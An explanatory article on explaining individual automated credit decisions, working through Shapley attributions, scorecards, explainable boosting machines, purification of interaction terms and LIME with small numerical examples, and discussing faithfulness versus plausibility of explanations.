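# Explaining individual automated decisions: ranked feature attributions, model-native attributions and their faithfulness

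## What a ranked explanation of one decision contains

A ranked explanation of an automated decision is a short list of the inputs that influenced it most, in descending order. Many lenders and employers use a statistical model to turn facts about a person into a number, then act on that number. The list explains one such number for one person. Researchers call the inputs *features* and the measures of influence used to rank them, one per feature, a *feature attribution*.

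A refused loan is the standard case. *Sample Form C-3* (2022), published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US federal regulator of consumer credit, is a sample letter for lenders that use credit scoring. It states that the application earned too few points and lists four reasons the applicant scored badly "compared with other applicants": insufficient bank references, type of occupation, insufficient credit experience, and the number of recent inquiries on the credit report. The letter doesn't show how much each reason lowered the score or describe the other applicants.

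Ranked lists of reasons exist partly because US credit law requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a refusal. Similarly, in a 2025 case about an Austrian credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that European data-protection law requires whoever controls an automated decision to describe the procedure and principles actually applied. Engineers also want these lists for debugging, since an odd feature at the top is a quick sign that a model has learned something it should not have.

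### From a score to a list

A model with three yes/no features is enough to show how a lender gets from a score to a letter. Let D equal 1 if the applicant has a late payment on record, U equal 1 if the applicant's card use is high relative to the credit limit, and S equal 1 if the credit history is short. Each is 0 otherwise. The model's score is

f = 2D + U + 3US

The score is the log-odds of default: the natural logarithm of the probability that the applicant defaults divided by the probability that the applicant does not. Higher is worse, and each extra point multiplies the odds of default by about 2.7. The lender refuses credit when the score exceeds 2.5. (These numbers suit arithmetic better than banking. A real model would include a negative constant to bring default rates down to something believable, and the lender would lower the threshold to match. None of the contributions below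 would change.)

The term 3US is an *interaction*, an effect that depends on two features together. High card use alone adds 1 point and a short history alone adds nothing, but the two together add 4.

| Late payment (D) | High card use (U) | Short history (S) | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | approve |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | approve |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | approve |
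| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | approve |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | refuse |

The applicant in this example has all three features, scores 6, and is refused. To explain the refusal, the lender follows a procedure from *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022), by Nair, Feng and colleagues at the US bank Wells Fargo. The lender picks a *reference*, an application it would have approved, subtracts the reference's score from the applicant's, and divides the difference among the features. Here the reference has none of the three features and scores 0, so there are 6 points to divide.

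The late payment's contribution can only be measured relative to a chosen reference. If the lender had picked a reference that also had a late payment (score 2, still an approval), the late payment would have contributed nothing to the difference in score, which would have been only 4 points.

With no interactions, each feature gets its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference's, which for the late payment is 2 × (1 − 0) = 2. The interaction is harder to divide because its 3 points belong to card use and short history jointly, and the list scores each feature separately. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) notes that attribution methods at the time could not represent an interaction directly and had to split its effect among the features involved. Nair and colleagues split it by averaging. Switching card use from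 the reference value to the applicant's adds 4 points if the history is short and 1 point if it is not, so card use gets 2.5. The same calculation for short history averages 3 and 0, and gives 1.5.

The three contributions are now 2.5 for card use, 2 for the late payment and 1.5 for the short history. They add up to 6, the whole difference between applicant and reference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of these methods, calls this property *completeness*. The contributions are also the features' Shapley values. A Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is a feature's average effect over every order in which the features could be switched on.

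Sorting puts card use first, then the late payment, then the short history. Cutting the list to two drops the short history, even though half of the 6 points would disappear without it. Some cutting is unavoidable because a learned model can use a very large set of features, and a full list would overwhelm the person reading it (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019, *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*). US rules set no fixed number of reasons, but the official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, says that more than four are unlikely to help.

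The lender still has to put the surviving features into words. The checklist in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* has a line for delinquent credit obligations, which fits the late payment, and one for limited credit experience, which would have fitted the short history. It has no line for high card use, so the lender has to write its own. Under the appendix, the lender can't just tick the closest available reason if that isn't the factor it used.

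### What the numbers are about

A contribution of 2 for the late payment is a *local* explanation because it concerns one output for one input. A *global* explanation describes the model across all inputs. The two are easy to confuse in a linear model. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains that the coefficient is a common global measure, and the coefficient times the person's value is a reasonable local one. The paper adds that the local measure implicitly compares the person with someone whose value is zero. In the credit example, the coefficient on late payments is 2 for everybody, but an applicant who has always paid on time gets a contribution of 0. Short history is harder to summarise globally because it contributes 3 points for people with high card use and nothing for everyone else.

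The numbers also describe the score rather than the decision. The table shows that the lender refuses exactly those applicants who have high card use and at least one of the other two features. Late payment and short history are interchangeable in that rule, but the list ranks one above the other because they contribute different amounts to the score (2 against 1.5). So the order of the second and third reasons reflects a difference in points that doesn't affect who gets a loan. The total doesn't match the decision either, since the contributions add up to 6 points but the applicant missed approval by 3.5.

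A *counterfactual explanation* identifies the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. For this applicant, the only single change that works is lowering card use, which reduces the score from 6 to 2. Removing the late payment would leave the score at 4, and a longer history would leave it at 3. The ranked list happens to put card use first, but it doesn't show that lowering card use would have been enough by itself. It also places the late payment above the short history, although fixing the history would take more points off this applicant's score. According to Barocas and colleagues, principal reasons are meant to explain what counted most against people, while counterfactuals are meant to show them what to do next time.

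Both kinds of explanation describe the model, not cause and effect in the world. Switching a feature off means changing one of the model's inputs while holding the others fixed, which people can rarely do in their own lives. Barocas and colleagues give the example of an applicant who takes a better-paid job, which raises their income but resets their length of employment, another input to the model. A feature can also make a large contribution to the score even if it gives the lender little information about default. In *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) observe that once a lender knows someone's payment history and recent inquiries, card use may add little information about the risk, yet the model can still assign it a large share of the score.

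### Read or constructed, exact or estimated

Whether an explanation method is trustworthy is a separate question from whether its numbers are "real" or "approximate", though people often use the second to judge the first.

Contributions differ in where they come from and in whether the procedure that produces them computes its target exactly or only estimates it. A contribution is *model-native* if the model itself computes it and combines it with others to produce the score, so that anyone with access to the model can read it off. It is *post-hoc* if a separate procedure constructs it afterwards from the finished model.

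The applicant's list already mixes numbers from the two origins. The 2 for the late payment is the value of 2D, which the model computes and adds in. The model also computes U, which is 1, and 3US, which is 3, but it never computes 2.5 or 1.5. Those come from a rule outside the model for dividing the joint term.

All the same, 2.5 is exact. It follows from the table by arithmetic, with no sampling and no rounding. So do several other sets of contributions, which rank the features differently:

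| Feature | Switched on alone, starting from the reference | Switched off alone, starting from the applicant | Joint term split equally | Joint term all to card use | Joint term all to short history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late payment (D) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| High card use (U) | 1 | 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Short history (S) | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 | 3 |
| Sum | 3 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Every entry is a correct calculation about the same model and applicant. Only the late payment gets the same number throughout, because it interacts with nothing. Short history's number ranges from 0 to 3, and its rank from last to first. The first two columns fail completeness because they don't sum to 6, but the other three all satisfy it. There are good arguments for splitting equally, mostly about treating features alike, but they support it only as a convention. Sarpong and Commey conclude more generally that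 no attribution method is free of assumptions, and that anyone who reports a ranking should also report the assumptions behind it.

A computer can score all eight combinations of three yes/no features. Switching thirty features between the applicant's values and the reference values gives more than a billion combinations, so software usually samples them or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. Chen and colleagues compared 24 algorithms for Shapley values and identified two sources of difficulty, which are how an algorithm removes a feature and how it then calculates the values. How to remove a feature is a choice about what to compute, but it can also introduce error when the algorithm has to estimate how the features vary together. The calculation can add estimation error of its own.

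The comparison marks only three of the 24 methods as free of both bias (systematic error) and variance (answers that change from run to run). One of these, interventional TreeSHAP, works on models made of many decision trees. Such a model adds up one value from each tree, and the sum contains no separate amount for card use. The algorithm constructs one that is exactly correct for the definition and reference cases it was given. A few of the other methods are free of variance but not of bias. They return the same answer every time, but it can be wrong, so getting identical numbers from a second run is weak evidence that the answer is correct.

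Model-native attributions have limits too. Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, describe a predictor that uses the same coefficients to make and explain each prediction. For each new case, the system uses a large pretrained model to find similar past cases, fits a linear correction to them, and adds that correction to a linear rule shared by the whole dataset. A feature's contribution is its combined coefficient times the difference between the person's value and the training average. The contributions plus a baseline add up exactly to the score, so they are model-native in the full sense. But Eisenberg and colleagues state that the contributions do not show how the features affected which past cases the system retrieved, or why the coefficients came out as they did. For example, an applicant's card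 use could matter mainly by determining whom the system compares them with, and a list of contributions would not show this.

A native contribution is guaranteed to be part of the model's calculation, but users have to check case by case whether a constructed one reflects that calculation.

 

For constructed numbers, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that post-hoc attribution can succeed, but that standard training does not guarantee this because the model was not trained to support it.

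### Faithful or merely convincing

Whether a list deserves trust is separate from whether people find it convincing. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argued that researchers should define and test these two properties separately, using the existing terms *plausibility* and *faithfulness*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe faithfulness as how accurately an explanation represents the model's behaviour for a particular input.

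If the lender's letter had named only the late payment and the short history, a loan officer would probably have found it plausible, since both commonly count against borrowers. But the letter would have omitted high card use, without which this applicant would have scored 2 and got the loan. An accurate reason can also seem implausible. In the US, the CFPB commentary requires a lender to disclose the actual reason even if the applicant cannot see how it relates to creditworthiness, and gives the age of the applicant's car as an example.

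Jacovi and Goldberg think it is dangerous to mistake a persuasive explanation for a faithful one, which reflects how the model reached its prediction. In their example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation. They also argue that asking people to rate explanations cannot show whether the explanations are faithful, because someone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation.

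Measuring whether explanations help people do better work doesn't test faithfulness either. They illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and their accuracy goes up, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Their follow-up paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), goes further and calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

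Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that a method labelled "inherently interpretable" needs checking with the same tests as any post-hoc method. They give the example of attention, the weights by which a language model draws on different words of its input. Researchers had treated these weights as built-in explanations, but later work cast doubt on whether they were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg would stop classifying explanations as either faithful or unfaithful, because any explanation shorter than the model loses something, and a determined critic can always find an input where the loss shows. They would instead ask how faithful a method is, and on which cases.

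The applicant's list shows why faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. Removing the late payment lowers the score by 2, whatever the other two features are, which matches the list. Removing the high card use lowers the score by 4 if the history is short and by 1 if it is not, but never by the 2.5 given in the list.

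## Scorecards and additive models: contributions read from the model

In the credit example, the lender needed a rule from outside the model to divide the joint term 3US between two features. A model that adds up one amount per feature has no joint terms, so it needs no such rule. Lenders have used one such model, the logistic scorecard, for decades. Kanziga, Gaba and Kanamugire (2026) observe in *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* that machine learning has still not displaced it in regulated retail lending.

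### How a scorecard builds its score

The developer of a scorecard starts by *binning*, which means cutting each feature into a few ranges. Every range then gets a number called its *weight of evidence*:

weight of evidence = ln (share of defaulters in the range ÷ share of non-defaulters in the range)

Sudjianto and Burakov define the sign so that a positive value means the range is more common among people who defaulted. Kanziga and colleagues put the non-defaulters in the numerator, so a positive value means lower risk. Anyone comparing two scorecards therefore has to check which convention each developer used.

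Here is the calculation for card use, with invented figures:

| Card use (share of limit) | Share of defaulters | Share of non-defaulters | Weight of evidence | Contribution (weight × 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 80% | 30% | 10% | 1.10 | 0.88 |
| 30% to 80% | 50% | 40% | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Below 30% | 20% | 50% | −0.92 | −0.73 |

If card use were the only feature, the developer could add a range's weight to the population's log-odds of default to get the log-odds for people in that range. With several features, adding the full weights would count the same financial trouble twice, because people who pay late also tend to run up card balances. So the developer fits a logistic regression, which gives each feature one coefficient to multiply its weights by. In the table, the coefficient is 0.8.

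The last step turns log-odds into points. Many lenders reverse the sign, so that more points are better, and choose a scale on which a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment. If that number is 20, one unit of log-odds equals 20 ÷ ln 2, or about 29 points, and the lowest range of card use adds about 47 points more than the highest. The applicant's score is the sum of the points for each feature, plus a constant.

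A scorecard gives everybody in a range the same points. In an example from Sudjianto and Burakov, card use of 85% gets the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. This makes the contributions easy to read, but it also means a standard scorecard can't represent an effect like 3US unless the developer adds a combined feature by hand.

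To explain a score, the lender measures each contribution from a reference value, as in the credit example:

contribution of feature j = βⱼ × (xⱼ − rⱼ)

Here βⱼ is the coefficient, xⱼ is the applicant's weight of evidence on the feature and rⱼ is the reference's. This is a *centred* contribution. The constant cancels, so these contributions satisfy completeness. For someone with card use above 80%, the contribution is 1.61 if the reference is in the lowest range and 0.70 if it is in the middle one. Leaving out the reference gives 0.88, which in effect compares the applicant with a range that is equally common among defaulters and non-defaulters. This scorecard has no such range.

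### Two correct rankings from one scorecard

Suppose an applicant earns 20 points on feature A and 25 on feature B.

| | Points earned | Maximum | Average | Points below maximum | Points below average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 20 | 60 | 30 | 40 | 10 |
| Feature B | 25 | 45 | 42 | 20 | 17 |

A is the main reason for the low score if we measure points below the maximum, but B is the main reason if we measure points below the average. Both columns are complete sets of centred contributions. The first adds up to the 60 points between this applicant and a perfect one, and the second adds up to the 27 points between this applicant and an average one.

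Ranking by points below maximum tends to favour features with a wide range of points, even where hardly anybody earns the top score. The average on A is only half the maximum, so most people lose a lot of points there. The average on B is close to the maximum, so this applicant's low score there is unusual. Ranking by points below average takes this into account, but the averages change whenever the lender's pool of applicants does, so someone's main reason can change even when the scorecard and their file stay the same.

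Sorting by raw points, with no reference, would be worse than either, because a feature worth at most 15 points would top the list of problems even for an applicant who had earned all 15.

A scorecard shows how many points an applicant earned on each feature, but the number lost depends on which group the applicant is compared with. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that the official guidance on US credit rules describes more than one comparison group.

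### Curves in place of points

A *generalised additive model* keeps the sum but lets each feature have a curve of any shape:

score = constant + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₂(x₁, x₂) + …

The terms with one feature are often called main effects. Optional terms with two features let the model include interactions like 3US. Statisticians introduced these models in the 1980s. The best-known modern version is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM). *InterpretML* (2019), the paper introducing Microsoft's software package of the same name, presents the EBM as a readable model with accuracy close to that of large collections of decision trees.

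*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes the training procedure. The software first divides each feature into fixed bins. It then goes through the features one at a time. For each one, it grows a small decision tree that uses only that feature to predict the model's remaining errors, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to that feature's curve. After the last feature, it starts again with the first. Training can take up to ten thousand rounds to converge, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025).

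Because each tree uses a single feature, all the trees for card use add up to one table with a value for each bin of card use. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes this step as collapsing the trees into the feature's curve. The finished model is therefore a kind of scorecard with many more bins. In an ordinary scorecard, the default rates in a feature's bins set the shape of its curve and the regression stretches or shrinks it, whereas an EBM learns the value of every bin while taking the other features into account.

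After fitting the one-feature curves, the software uses a quick test called FAST to pick out the most important pairs of features, then fits a pair term, a two-way table, for each. This order keeps as much as possible in the one-feature curves.

To explain one score, the lender looks up the applicant's value on every curve and in every pair table and sorts the values by size. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) gives an example from a related model that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For one passenger, the model adds a constant of −0.010 to three terms, 0.005, −2.012 and 0.097, and gets about −1.92, so it predicts death. The −2.012 term accounts for nearly all of the total, but each term in this model is a function of two features, so the top entry on the passenger's list is a pair of features.

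The same thing happens with the lender's model from the first section, f = 2D + U + 3US, which is already additive with one pair term. For the applicant who has all three features, the list is "high card use and short history together" (3 points), late payment (2), then high card use (1). Every number is part of the model's calculation. A short history has no entry of its own because it appears only in the pair term.

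### Why a pair term has no unique split

That list depends on how someone happened to write the model down. With ½ as the midpoint between 0 and 1, the joint term can also take this form:

3US = 0.75 + 1.5(U − ½) + 1.5(S − ½) + 3(U − ½)(S − ½)

The two sides give every applicant the same score, so no amount of data could show which version is right. The left side is a single pair term, worth 3 for someone with both features. The right side is the sum of a constant, a term for card use, a term for short history and a pair term, each worth 0.75 for the same person.

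To choose between such versions, Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that a pair term should contain only what one-feature terms cannot express. Their algorithm, *purification*, subtracts the average of each row of the pair table from that row and adds it to the curve of the feature that defines the row. It does the same for the columns and repeats until every row and column averages zero. Finally, it moves the average of each curve into the constant. None of these steps changes the model's predictions.

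The table for 3US has a 3 in one corner and zeros elsewhere. If all four combinations are equally common, the row for high card use averages 1.5. Moving this average to the card-use curve leaves −1.5 and 1.5 in the row. The column averages are now −0.75 and 0.75, which move to the short-history curve. The pair table then contains 0.75 where U and S match and −0.75 where they differ. One pass is enough here, while other weights take a few more. Lengerich and colleagues prove that the algorithm always converges.

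Purifying the whole model changes the applicant's list (this assumes that late payments are also a fifty-fifty matter):

| Term | Model as first written | After purification |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 2.25 |
| Late payment | 2 | 1 |
| High card use | 1 | 1.25 |
| Short history | 0 | 0.75 |
| Card use and history together | 3 | 0.75 |
| Score | 6 | 6 |

Card use moves from third place to first, and short history appears on the list. Part of the change comes from the reference, which for purified terms is an average applicant. Half of all applicants have a late payment, so having one now counts for 1 point instead of 2.

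The effect can be large in real models. Lengerich and colleagues studied boosted trees that predicted California house prices, with each tree able to use two features. The table for latitude and longitude placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean until purification corrected it. In models of criminal reoffending, purification changed the sign of many main effects. EBMs need less correction because of the order in which their terms are trained, but purification still noticeably altered some of their curves, including one for a blood test in a model of deaths in intensive care.

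Deleting the purified pair term leaves −0.75 + 2D + 2.5U + 1.5S, which is the closest model without interactions, measured by average squared error. Compared with an applicant who has none of the three features, its contributions are 2.5 for card use, 2 for the late payment and 1.5 for short history. The first section had to split the joint term equally to get these numbers, but here they can be read directly from the model. However, this is a different model, and it changes one decision. An applicant with a late payment and a short history but low card use scored 2 in the original model and got the loan. The new model scores the same applicant 2.75, which is over the threshold of 2.5, so the loan is refused.

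### What correlated features do to the curves

Purification needs to know how common each combination of features is, because the averages depend on it. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, show that yes/no features have exactly one pure split for any given set of frequencies, provided that every combination sometimes occurs. Applying their condition to 3US gives these values for an applicant with both features:

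| How common the combinations are | Constant | Card use | Short history | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four equally common | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Correlated: 40% have both, 40% neither, 10% each one alone | 1.20 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Unrelated and uncommon: 20% have each | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 1.92 |

The interaction looks minor in the second row and dominant in the third, although the model and the applicant are the same. Lengerich and colleagues consider the true data distribution the correct one to use, but nobody knows it exactly, and they found that different estimates of it could change the purified effects dramatically. If some combinations never occur, which is common in practice, Ferrere and colleagues say there is no agreed way to choose a best split.

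Correlation also affects how training divides credit between features that carry the same information. Suppose the lender's data record late payments in two identical columns. Any division of the 2 points between the columns gives the same scores, but the EBM's training procedure divides them almost equally. With a learning rate of 0.01, the first column accounts for 1% of the remaining error, the second accounts for 1% of what is left, and so on, and they finish with 50.3% and 49.7% of the credit. With a learning rate of 1, the first column would get all the credit.

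Equal shares push late payments down the list. In the model without interactions, late payments contribute 2 points in total, but as two entries of about 1 point each they would both rank below short history at 1.5. A lender who reports only the top two reasons would leave late payments out. Grouping related columns before ranking avoids this. Sudjianto and Burakov treat balance, limit and utilisation as a single block for a similar reason.

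In an EBM, the value that a one-feature term adds for card use depends on card use alone. Some neural networks also build their score from explicit contributions, but calculate each one from the whole input. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks*, Ji, Sun and colleagues (2025) warn that without further constraints such contributions may encode spurious correlations or depend on interactions among many features. A number labelled "card use" in such a network is model-native, but it may partly reflect something other than card use.

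### What additive models cost in accuracy

How much accuracy a lender loses by choosing an additive model depends on how much the features interact. Koike trained EBMs with and without pair terms on six datasets. Adding pairs cut the typical error in predicting bicycle rentals from 99.8 to 49.4. For predicting diabetes, it raised AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, only from 0.829 to 0.831. Plain logistic regression reached 0.825.

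Pair terms don't help with effects that involve many features at once, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy on datasets where such effects dominate.

The broadest comparison is TabArena, a public leaderboard that Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, set up with 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess, and a lead of 400 points means that the stronger model should win about ten times out of eleven. *TabAbax* (2026) reproduces the standings of October 2026, which include these:

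| Model | Elo | Average gap to the best model on each dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained on many tables) | 1,957 | 4.4% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees, tuned) | 1,410 | 17.1% |
| XGBoost (boosted trees, tuned) | 1,359 | 17.8% |
| EBM (tuned) | 1,254 | 20.6% |

By these ratings, LightGBM should beat an EBM on about 71% of datasets. Elo counts wins but ignores their size, and the last column suggests that the EBM usually loses to boosted trees by a small margin. With default settings, the EBM (1,192) and LightGBM (1,184) are rated almost the same. The gap between all of these models and the new pretrained ones is larger, so choosing an additive model now gives up more predictive performance than it did when boosted trees were the main alternative.

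Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, got a better result with their own additive model. It came 11th of 29 on 100 datasets with numerical targets and 7th of 32 on 200 classification datasets. They also tested it on cases from regions of the data they had withheld from training. There it lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets, though two datasets account for more than half of the average advantage. The model is additive, but it includes a term for every pair of features, so thirty features produce 435 pair tables, too many for anyone to read.

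Kanziga and colleagues compared logistic regression with XGBoost. XGBoost's AUC was 0.056 higher on a dataset of credit card defaults in Taiwan and 0.019 higher on survey data from East Africa, where the task was to predict who has a bank account. These gaps are the performance lost by choosing a scorecard over XGBoost. An EBM should lose less, and *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* cites tests from 2023 in which an EBM performed about as well as XGBoost.

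A lender also can't look up in advance which readable model will do best. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested sixteen of them on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, but the models had no stable ranking for yes/no outcomes such as default.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

The best-known case for using such models anyway is a 2019 paper by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. She urged developers to use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black-box ones. She argued that an explanation that matched the black box everywhere would be the same model, so the black box would be unnecessary. Any other explanation must be wrong somewhere, and a refused applicant can't tell whether it is wrong about them.

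Rudin also denied that interpretability generally requires sacrificing accuracy, at least when the features are meaningful. Many models often fit the same data about equally well, and some of them are likely to be simple. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites an earlier finding by the statistician David Hand that simple models often achieve more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones.

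The claim that interpretable models are just as accurate holds up fairly well against boosted trees and less well against the pretrained models of 2026. In lending, lower accuracy means more bad loans or more refusals of people who would have repaid, so it hurts applicants as well as lenders. Rudin's objection was strongest where an interpretable model does just as well, so this doesn't refute it, but lenders have to check whether theirs does.

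Lenders can also try to keep a scorecard's readable contributions without giving up accuracy. Kanziga and colleagues add a correction from boosted trees to a scorecard, and the combined model matches the accuracy of XGBoost on the Taiwanese data. But the scorecard accounted for at least 90% of the prediction for only 6.3% of the people tested. For the rest, a post-hoc method has to supply a larger part of the explanation.

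The argument that explanations must be wrong works best against methods that replace the model with a simpler imitation. It has less force against a number like the 2.5 for card use, which follows exactly from the model's scores and a stated rule. Nor does a readable model escape the problem completely, since a list of the top four terms leaves out the others, and a pair term can put different features at the top depending on how someone splits it. Billa and colleagues write that interpretable models guarantee an exact account of their own logic. That is true of the full sum. (It also makes these models useful for testing post-hoc methods, because the right answer is known.)

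Koike objects that people can see a curve without understanding it. The curves and pair tables EBMs learn are often too jagged for an expert to check against what is known about the subject. Koike's own model allows only smooth hills and valleys. Its error on the bicycle data was 66.0, between the errors of the EBM with pairs and the EBM without them.

Experts who can read the curves sometimes find that the model has learned a rule they would never act on. Lengerich and colleagues mention an additive model that linked asthma to a *lower* risk of dying from pneumonia. A hospital that used it to decide whom to admit might have sent high-risk patients home. The explanation was exact, and it was useful because it showed doctors a rule they needed to remove. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) includes expert review in its method. It first trains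 an EBM for accuracy, then has experts delete or add terms, even if this makes the model less accurate.

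## LIME and Shapley values: contributions estimated from outside

Many models have no curves or points to read. A lender that uses a large neural network, or buys its scores from a vendor, may only be able to submit applications and see the scores. LIME and Shapley values both work under this restriction. They change the applicant's features, record how the score changes, and turn those changes into one number per feature.

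### Fitting a line near one applicant

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations. It fits a simple model, called a *surrogate*, to the scores of cases near the one being explained. The usual version works like this:

1. Describe the applicant by a row of switches, one per feature. "On" means the applicant's own value and "off" means some other value.
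2. Turn off random switches to make a few thousand variations of the applicant, and score each one with the real model.
3. Give each variation the weight exp(−distance² ÷ σ²), so that close copies of the applicant count most. The number σ is the *kernel width*, and a small σ makes the weights fall off quickly.
4. Pick at most K features with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero. Then fit a weighted linear regression to those K features and report its coefficients.

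With 5,000 variations, this took Ribeiro and colleagues under three seconds on a laptop for a model made of 1,000 decision trees.

LIME can expose gross errors in a classifier that seems trustworthy from its accuracy alone. Ribeiro and colleagues tried it on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. For one post, the words LIME ranked highest included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

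### How the kernel width changes the list

The credit example, f = 2D + U + 3US, has only eight variations, so we can fit the surrogate to all of them without sampling. Let "off" mean the reference value of 0, and let the squared distance be the number of features switched off. Each switched-off feature then multiplies a variation's weight by the same factor, exp(−1 ÷ σ²).

| Factor per switched-off feature | Late payment (D) | High card use (U) | Short history (S) | Surrogate's score for the applicant (model: 6) | Surrogate's score for the reference (model: 0) |
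|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal weights) | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 5.25 | −0.75 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 5.67 | −1.33 |
| 1/10 | 2 | 3.73 | 2.73 | 5.98 | −2.48 |
| Close to 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 6 | −3 |

The late payment and the short history swap ranks when the factor drops below one half, at a σ of about 1.2. A lender that reports two reasons would list card use and either the late payment, if the kernel is wide, or the short history, if it is narrow.

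I don't think either end of the table is the correct one. Equal weights give the average effect of each feature over all eight combinations. Weights concentrated on the applicant give the effect of changing one feature while the rest stay fixed, and they reproduce the "switched off alone" column from the first section. That surrogate matches the applicant perfectly but is off by 3 points on the reference. Sarpong and Commey include the choice of neighbourhood among the assumptions a study should report.

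Narrow kernels also need more samples, because they give most of the variations almost no weight. *GLIME* (2023) gives a sample size sufficient for stable coefficients, which includes the factor exp(4 ÷ σ²). Reducing σ from 1 to 0.5 multiplies that sample size by about 160,000. This is an upper bound, so far fewer samples may be enough in practice, but a more local explanation will probably be noisier.

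### Features that LIME can miss

LIME's software divides each numerical feature's range into bins, usually at the quartiles of the training data. A feature counts as "on" when a sampled case falls into the same bin as the applicant. In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived the coefficients this procedure gives when the model is linear. Each coefficient is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, so LIME picks up real effects. However, the constant of proportionality depends on the kernel width and on where the applicant falls within the bin, and it can be zero.

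Suppose a score rises steadily with card use, which averages 50% of the limit with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The applicant's card use is 62%, near the top of one of four bins, which runs from 50% to 63.5%. The coefficient for card use is the weighted average score inside the bin minus the weighted average outside it. With a wide kernel, the cases outside the bin mostly have lower card use, so the coefficient is correctly positive. With a narrow kernel, most of the weight outside the bin falls on cases just above 63.5%, where scores are higher, so the coefficient is negative. At a kernel width of about 18 points, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula gives a coefficient of exactly zero, so card use drops off the list even though the model depends on it.

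If the kernel is narrower still, only cases in the applicant's own bins count. All the switches are on in these cases, so the surrogate has no variation to fit and becomes a constant. Garreau and von Luxburg also show that the surrogate's error at the applicant doesn't generally go to zero. The surrogate predicts one value for the whole bin, while the real score keeps rising across it.

*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) extended the analysis to the software's default settings and to other kinds of model. LIME correctly ignores features that a linear model doesn't use, but for models that divide the inputs into regions, as decision trees do, it produces artefacts that may mislead. This matters to lenders because boosted trees are the usual alternative to a scorecard. LIME does better on text, where *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) finds that it gives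 meaningful explanations for linear models and simple decision trees.

### What the surrogate's coefficients are true of

The coefficients in the table above are exact for the surrogate, but they apply to the lender's model only as far as the surrogate fits it. With equal weights, the surrogate accounts for 85% of the variation in the eight scores and is off by 0.75 points on each. Ribeiro and colleagues suggested estimating the fit on the sampled cases and showing it to the user, which seems like the minimum a user should be shown.

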